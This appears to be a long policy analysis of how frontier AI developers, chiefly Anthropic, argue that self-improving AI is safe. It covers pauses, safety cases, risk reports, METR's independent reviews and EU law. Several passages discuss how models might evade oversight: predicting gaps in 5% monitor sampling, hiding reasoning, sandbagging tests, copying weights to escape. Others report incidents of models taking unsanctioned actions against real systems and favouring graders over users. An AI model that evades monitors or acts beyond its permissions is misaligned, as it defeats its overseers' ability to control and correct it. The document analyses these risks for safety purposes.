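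Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days almost laughably short. Häggström had compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. The criticism is fair if the delay is meant to gain time, but the work people can do during the delay is a better justification for it. Two weeks is enough to rerun important tests on the finished model, and a hundred people working on safety during the other delay, which lasts six weeks, would contribute more than 11 years of work.

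#### Whether one company's pause helps

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement with 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down immediately.

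AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if they all slowed down, but each company fears losing if it slows down alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week pause would use up almost half of it.

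That is hard to reconcile with Lifland's estimate. If the delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days, it gains little time but also gives careless rivals almost no advantage. If it sets Anthropic back the full six weeks, it is a much more serious safeguard but also a much greater sacrifice. The usual objection to pausing alone is therefore weak against measures this mild.

Amodei thinks a company can also change what its rivals do. In this "race to the top", job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turn down why, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy the racing as well as the safety practices, which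 is not worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. A company in second place could also set an example.

Lifland argues that no American slowdown would be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. So they disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, and whether China would accept a deal.

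An agreement would also need rules for starting and ending a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer should stop certain work whenever its model fails a set of safety evaluations. Other developers would learn of the danger and stop related work, and each would resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. Such a scheme can work only once companies know how to hold back a model and can show others that they are doing it. Lifland sees the 14-day wait as useful practice for this. It would be more useful if Anthropic published what its reviewers found during each wait, how much research the wait delayed, and whether anyone used the new model for capabilities work before the wait ended.

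## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Tests, safeguards and pauses reduce the risk of a self-improving system, but some risk always remains, and someone has to decide whether it is small enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can challenge them. It starts with a top claim about one system, used in one way for a stated time, and breaks it down into sub-claims that would together establish it, each supported by evidence. It also lists defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a sub-claim if justified.

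Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent edit its internal software for a month. The top claim is that the chance of serious damage in that month is below one in 10,000.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to break a permission rule | No violations in 300 test tasks | The agent recognised the tests |
| If it tries, the isolation of its computer stops it | A team of attackers failed to get out | Someone changed the settings afterwards |
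| If it gets out, staff notice and undo the damage within a day | Drills with planted intrusions | The agent can edit the logs |
| The agent in use is the one the company tested | A record of every change | An update missing from the record |

Damage can occur only if the first three sub-claims fail at the same time. All three depend on the fourth, because their evidence comes entirely from the tested version. In a self-improving system, the fourth becomes false at the first update unless the company retests the system or shows that the update makes no difference.

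Some defeaters contradict a sub-claim directly, such as a record of the agent breaking the rule last week. Others only remove the support for it. If the agent recognised that it was being tested, it might still follow the rule in real work, but the 300 clean results would be weak evidence that it does. Defeaters of this second kind are easy to overlook because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Anthropic's case about misalignment

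Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 is the fullest real example. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. It defines risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic argues separately that little of this risk comes from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, or from routes outside its eight pathways. It divides the rest into three kinds:

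- known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists;
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would affect such a wide range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it;
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

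*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs how Anthropic rates the factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

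Mowshowitz points out that the split and the formula are true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure the factors. The structure still helps critics, because they can accept one factor and dispute another.

Anthropic argues that the known misalignment in its models would do limited harm. The models have misbehaved, but the company thinks they were only trying too hard to do the assigned task. It also argues that unknown pervasive misalignment is unlikely, because earlier models with similar training showed no sign of it, and because models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned behaved badly in ways that were easy to spot. Anthropic became less confident about the second reason after the Hugging Face incident.

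The evidence on context-dependent misalignment is similar but weaker, because rare behaviour is harder to find. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. Mowshowitz objects that the triggering context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such misalignment could be more dangerous than the pervasive kind, although it would appear in fewer situations.

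Claim 5, on safeguards, has four steps: a model would have to attempt harm repeatedly, some attempts would occur under monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then limit the damage. For some kinds of internal tool use, the monitors check only a 5% sample. A single harmful action there would have a 95% chance of escaping the sample, but after 59 attempts the chance that at least one had been sampled would exceed 95% (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). This assumes that the attempts are spread at random and that the monitors detect harm in the actions they check. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

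Repetition gives no protection against harm that needs only one success, such as a model copying its weights to outside computers. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably detect and contain such an escape. Mowshowitz finds this argument unconvincing and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well.

### The claim that supports the others

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Much of the case depends on inferring that a problem is absent because nobody has seen it, which works only if models cannot hide the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

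The evidence comes from tests in which models did badly when they had to reason without writing it down, keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, or disguise their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model good at these things might also recognise the tests and hide its abilities.

A fault in Anthropic's training also weakens the claim. Written reasoning is most informative when training puts no pressure on what it contains. Anthropic mistakenly let its graders see the reasoning in some training episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimates that this happened in 0.2% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, so these figures may be too low.

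The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude usefully raised the worry that training might have fitted the models to the alignment tests, though its review is not an independent check.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. "Harm" is the chance of a catastrophe within a year if that kind of misalignment exists and nothing stops it.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share unmitigated | Risk |
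|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00025 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | | 0.00045 |

The total is about one in 2,200. The two unknown kinds of misalignment have low probabilities partly because the models passed alignment tests. If there was a 2% chance of pervasive misalignment before testing and the tests miss one case in 20, the probability that it is present but undetected is 0.001. If the chance of context-dependent misalignment was 10% and the tests miss half the cases, that probability is 0.05.

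Now suppose Claim 1 is false, and the models can fool both the tests and the safeguards. The tests then provide no reassurance, so the probabilities return to 2% and 10%, and all the harm goes unmitigated:

1 × 0.001 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.013

That is about one in 77, or 29 times the first answer. An assessor who is 90% sure of Claim 1 should combine the two results: 0.9 × 0.00045 + 0.1 × 0.013 = 0.0017, or about one in 590. Three-quarters of this risk comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is wrong.

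As in the earlier fault tree, the shared failure matters more than the strength of each barrier. Making the safeguards twice as good against models that can't hide reduces the overall risk by only 12%, while finding evidence that halves the doubt about Claim 1 reduces it by 37%.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic first tried this kind of report on its summer 2025 models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk very low but "not fully negligible", and Anthropic gave a nearly identical verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In August the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain.

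Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can't consistently rate the overall risk as "very low", because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

One of the incidents bore directly on Claim 2, that known misalignment does little harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The UK institute disclosed this on 4 August, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when the risk report came out ten days later. There was therefore an unresolved reason to doubt Claim 2 when the report was published. Raising the rating was reasonable, but waiting to review the transcripts would have been better.

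Other defeaters went unnoticed for months. In August Anthropic, which had already disclosed three cases of a model breaking into a real outside system during a test, found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the break-in to January and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose risk the company rated "very low" the following month. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, which gives some reassurance about what remains undiscovered.

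Anthropic also found that it had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted eleven months. The traffic was exempt because it was labeled for internal use. Anthropic's February case had relied on those filters, and the company has since raised its February rating for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

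### What "low" means

Anthropic gives no strict definition of its ratings, and even careful readers can lose track of them.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later changed to low) | Low |
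| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", although February's table rated it "very low". The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic described all four risks as "low" in the text below that table.

The company does use numbers for one threat, an attack with a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19. It puts the chance that a given group attempts to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5–20% per decade. It concludes that estimates of the risk go as low as one in 20,000 per decade, with one in 50 at the high end. Readers can dispute each of these numbers more precisely than they could dispute the word "low".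 Mowshowitz, for example, thinks the 5–20% range is far too low given the history of accidents.

One in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, or 2,000 times the limit the town council set for its footbridge. The council chose its limit before the engineer estimated the risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management, and rating a risk without first setting a limit is a clear example. Rough numerical ranges would be enough to set a limit. If "low" meant between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, readers could at least tell whether they disagreed with Anthropic about the danger or only about what "low" means.

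### Arguments that expire

A developer can argue that a model could not cause a catastrophe, would not try to, or would not get past the safeguards. Inability is the easiest of these to test, but the argument stops working as models improve. In February, one of Anthropic's four main claims about misalignment relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6's limited ability at long software tasks, but none of the eight main claims in August relied on such a limit.

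Anthropic's case on automated research is also partly an argument from inability, and its margin is shrinking. On the company's test of diagnosing past research problems, a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8%, which is 22 points below that threshold, 8 points above Mythos Preview and 12.5 above Mythos 5. Two or three more gains of that size would bring a model to 85%. A developer could set a condition, such as a test score, at which each argument of this kind expires, and prepare a new argument before a model meets that condition.

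A record of good behaviour can also lose its value. Mowshowitz argues that a model intelligent enough to see that sabotage would fail has no reason to attempt it, and might start only once it could succeed. Its earlier good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it would behave after that point. Anthropic lists sudden changes of this kind among the limitations of its case.

### Risk that would exist anyway

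A developer can also concede that the total risk is high but argue that its own contribution, the marginal risk, is small. Since February, Anthropic has therefore assessed both marginal risk and absolute risk, the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices.

Marginal risk is relevant because a decision should depend on what it would change, but it becomes misleading when every company uses it. Suppose five companies pursue self-improvement by the same method, and there is a 10% chance that the method is inherently disastrous, so that one company using it is enough to cause the disaster. Each company can truthfully report that it adds no risk, since the other four would cause the disaster anyway. The total risk is still 10%, which an estimate of absolute risk would show but none of these reports do.

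Anthropic is also partly responsible for the baseline, the risk that would supposedly exist without it. It acknowledges that it speeds up its rivals, who copy its models' outputs, learn from its research and attract investment because of its success. Against this, it counts benefits such as delaying the release of Mythos Preview, supporting safety laws and publishing information about risks, and it concludes that continuing passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees merit in several of these benefits but notes that Anthropic can't be an objective judge of the total.

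Others reject the conclusion. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, critics objected in a public statement that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The tension is real, but whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped depends on what its rivals would do.

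### Conitzer's game

Conitzer uses game theory to analyse that question. In the model, two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to both parties. If both start, each suffers expected damage of 2r. The table shows one party's payoff.

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
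| Hold back | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a party's payoff by 1 − r whatever its rival does, so each party starts if r is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is negative if r is above ½.

If r is ¼, both parties start and each gains ½. If r is ¾, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both start and each loses ½, although both would have been better off holding back. If r is 3/2, starting harms the party that does it, so neither has any reason to start.

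The third result changes if two attempts are no more dangerous than one, as when self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. If both parties start, each then gets 1 − r. Suppose r is 3/2. A party whose rival has started loses ½ by joining in and 3/2 by holding back, so it joins in. If the rival holds back, the party loses ½ by starting and nothing by holding back, so it holds back too. Both starting and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and the parties need to coordinate on holding back, which is better for both.

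Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if one does, the other loses nothing by doing the same. They could have formed the habit by always burning tiny candles, then kept it when only large ones were on sale. Conitzer suggests that AI companies may likewise expect everyone to push ahead because everyone always has.

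Marginal-risk reasoning covers only the case where the rival starts, so it can keep both parties in the worse outcome, even if the damage from their attempts overlaps only partly. If the second attempt adds a fraction a of the first one's damage, a company that joins a rival gains 1 and loses a × r. With r at 3/2, joining leaves it better off whenever a is below two-thirds. A company that uses this argument should therefore also report what it would do if its rivals held back, and what it has done to find out whether they would.

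The game includes only the two companies, but the public would suffer the damage too, so a choice that benefits both companies can still be bad. It also assumes that both companies know r. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to call self-improvement safe, and adds that starting self-improvement is seldom a single decision unless people agree on a clear red line.

### A case for a whole lineage

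A safety case about one model can be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* appeared in full on 28 October 2025 but relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August. Its case extended to Claude Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which customers were already using when the report came out.

The August 2026 report likewise assesses only present models, though it includes how their misalignment could affect later ones. Anthropic's argument about hidden weaknesses in code relies partly on a promise that "we would invest the resources necessary if required". Mowshowitz asks for a commitment that specifies when that investment would be required and what the company would do.

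A case for a lineage would need a top claim about the improvement process: that for as long as it runs, it will not produce an unsafe version that escapes correction. To support this, a developer would have to show that:

- the starting version is safe enough, which an ordinary safety case can argue;
- each accepted update adds no more than a stated amount of risk, even when an earlier version wrote it;
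- the tests, logs and means of stopping stay outside the system's control;
- the developer can find every copy, skill and successor that derives from a faulty version;
- the process stops when any of these conditions no longer holds.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If a developer accepts a 1% chance of serious harm over 50 updates, each update may add only about 0.02%. Even a record of 50 earlier updates with no loss of safety would show only that the chance of a loss is below about 6% per update. Safeguards would then have to prevent serious harm in all but about one in 300 of the cases where safety is lost (0.02 ÷ 6).

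Safeguards that strong may be possible for a small agent that runs in isolation on an unchanging language model, because the model limits what the agent can learn to do. In a company's main research programme, each generation is more capable than the one the developer tested the safeguards on, so the developer would have to retest them before each new generation starts work on its successor.

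## Independent review of the developer's assessment

Developers write their own safety cases, mostly from evidence that nobody outside the company can see. An outside reviewer can check the reasoning from the published text, but needs access to the company's models and records to check the evidence.

### What a reviewer has to see

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, and testing the model alone cannot reveal, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model.

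To check a claim about self-improvement, a reviewer needs test scores for unreleased models and the dates when staff began using them. Release dates can give a false impression of the pace of progress. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and releases each one three months later. If it then releases the next model as soon as it is finished, the two releases are only a month apart, and the public may conclude that progress has become four times as fast. Brinsa notes that METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by using the date each model became available to most employees.

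Scores and dates show how fast models are improving, but not why. Records of computing power and headcount help a reviewer rule out causes other than AI, and interviews with researchers help the reviewer interpret the numbers. Training records matter because behaviour can change during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put the grader's preferences above the user's instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

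Reviewers also need to test the safeguards by attacking them. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In the first, a METR employee tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in the second, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

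In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR agreed with the conclusion, but judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence was inadequate to establish it.

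The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

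Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, one of them never gave the lower answer. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias the result, because anyone who chose the lowest answer by mistake doesn't get the same chance to correct it. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16.

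The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the stricter safety level that a worrying result could have triggered, and its key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had not used for long.

METR recommended that Anthropic change future surveys in several ways:

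- offer an answer such as "<1% chance", or let people give any percentage;
- survey more people, and report what access each had to the model and for how long;
- use neutral wording.

It also suggested evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time and spending on the various inputs to AI research.

METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking acceleration short of full automation and for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, including weapons research. METR thought AI research probably would give that warning but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

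#### Why METR still agreed

If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR had relied on similar evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

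Neither kind of evidence would be available for an unreleased model that METR had not tested. Nobody outside Anthropic has used Model 2, so months without public reports of trouble would provide no evidence about it. A developer therefore has to give reviewers much better private evidence about its internal models than Anthropic gave about Opus 4.6.

The review also lagged behind Anthropic's model development. METR began on 6 March, when Anthropic had already been using the stronger Mythos Preview internally for ten days. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days and a full draft after 39, and published the review on 8 May, after 63 days. The review did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month before publication.

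Even so, the review led to corrections. Anthropic was expected to fix its description of the survey, so METR wrote a second version of the review without the criticisms that the changes would resolve. Because this was a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it made no redactions. METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

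### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

The terms for independent evaluators had improved by autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

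OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. The programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise.

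The nonprofit laboratory Transluce published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic and with the rule for external reviews in Anthropic's scaling policy.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Reviewer under Anthropic's policy |
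|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | The risk report, nearly unredacted, and probably answers to follow-up questions |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but no results about internal-only models | Yes, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct |
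| Power to redact | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | The reviewer must keep confidential information secret |
| Payment | None for the November assessment, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | No fee specified; the reviewer may have no financial interest in Anthropic |
| Who selects the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | Anthropic, after consulting its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval |

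OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction for assessing self-improvement, because those models are the most likely to be building their successors. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them. It will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should show readers where the assessment is weakest.

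Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, and whether anyone could detect this in the models' reasoning. They will look at training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

METR depends on companies much more for access than for money, so its need for access is probably the greater threat to its independence. It can't do this work if companies stop letting it in. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the free model access mostly for data analysis.

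Developers can decline outside review at any time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Anthropic's comparison of outside reviewers to bank examiners fails here because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Examiners also keep many of their findings secret, but they report to an authority that can order the bank to change.

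### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Anthropic must get at least one full external review of a risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each make that judgement. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version omits too much. The Trust can also request a review even when none is required.

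The first condition is weaker because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. The rule therefore doesn't require a review when Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, which is when a review would be most useful. In its review of the August report, METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had invited that review even though it had not concluded that the models had crossed it.

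Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but it is still unclear whether the next report needs a review. The announcement was based on expectations about future models, so the rule, read literally, might not apply to a report that covers only current ones. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating that the rule now applies to every report.

When the rule does apply, Anthropic must send the report to a reviewer within a week of sending it to its board and the Trust. It asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. METR's draft in the spring took 39 days, so the deadline is demanding but not unrealistic. The reviewer comments on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and ways to reduce the risk, and judges whether the redactions are justified. But Anthropic can approve the report and act on it before the review is finished. The policy says only that Anthropic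 will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

### The redactions in the November assessment

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which tested how well a review works when the company being reviewed controls the evidence. METR did most of the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. According to Brinsa, METR still got more access than it expected.

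Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but can't tell whether they would have interpreted the missing evidence as METR did.

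On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the missing information was highly sensitive commercially and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for not publishing information does not justify withholding it from a committee.

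Anthropic's reason for secrecy is strongest for research methods. If the redacted pages describe a way to make training twice as efficient, publishing them could help every rival go faster and leave everyone less time to prepare. The reason is much weaker for broad totals, such as how much of the company's computing power goes to safety. Secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them. In November, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

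Byrne's second request is harder to refuse, because a confidential copy would help rivals only if it leaked. A leak is possible, since attackers stole a key from METR earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But Anthropic already accepts some risk of leaks when it shares unredacted risk reports with hundreds of employees. It could let a few committee members read the assessment in a secure room without giving them a copy.

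### The case for compulsory disclosure

Giving a few reviewers better access may not be enough, because experts do not yet agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature while companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Accountants can audit a company's books in private because they share rules for what the books should contain. AI evaluators have no such rules, and developing them requires many researchers to see the evidence and argue about it. The November assessment supports this view, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that readers could not see.

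In June 2025, METR published a preliminary note on what companies should disclose. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR recommended in the note that developers share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, even if they never release them. Developers could share the more sensitive information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR now also has a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks.

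A developer of self-improving AI could publish the date each strong model entered wide internal use, along with its main test scores. Outside researchers could see the staff surveys and the records of behaviour during training. Only a government body or a trusted intermediary would see details of more efficient algorithms. Rivals would learn little, but Parliament or a similar body could still check the most important evidence.

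If disclosure were voluntary, each company could withhold whatever was inconvenient. A company that was the only one to disclose its methods would also be at a disadvantage, because it would help its rivals and learn nothing in return. Requiring every developer to disclose the same things would remove this disadvantage. Anthropic concedes part of the argument in its own policy, where it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is good enough.

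In March 2025, METR advised the US government to prepare for compulsory reporting of large training runs and outside oversight of developers' safety plans. It also recommended measuring how far the leading American developers had automated their research. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) whether companies should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent testing. Anthropic's review rule currently lets the company make that decision for its own models.

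METR acknowledged in its 2025 note that requiring companies to disclose every risk they discover gives them a reason not to look. A rule could reduce this problem by specifying what companies must measure as well as what they must disclose. Companies already keep records of headcount, computing power and when staff get access to a new model, so they could not avoid disclosing these by running fewer safety tests. But a company could choose easy tests for sabotage, so the reviewer would need the right to choose those tests and run them on the internal model.

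## What laws and government standards already require

The law already requires some disclosure about AI models. The European Union's duties for developers of the most capable models began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Legislators designed most of these rules around product releases, so the rules cover self-improvement unevenly. For each one, an assessor needs to know whether it mentions self-improvement or loss of control, whether it covers a model that only its developer uses, whether a change to the model requires a new assessment, and who can enforce it.

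### The European Union

Among developers of general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These risks include those that arise during development. The Act's preamble mentions the risk of models copying themselves or training other models.

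In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter requires every signatory to assess the risk of losing control of its model, and it lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models among the possible causes. No other law or government standard discussed here addresses self-improvement so directly.

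#### Whether internal use counts

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to the preamble, a developer also has no duties for a model it uses only internally, unless that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights. But the preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

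The text can be read either way on whether a developer's internal research model is essential to a product. The developer could argue that it isn't, because staff could do the same work more slowly. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reply that a model which writes the training code for next year's product is essential to that product.

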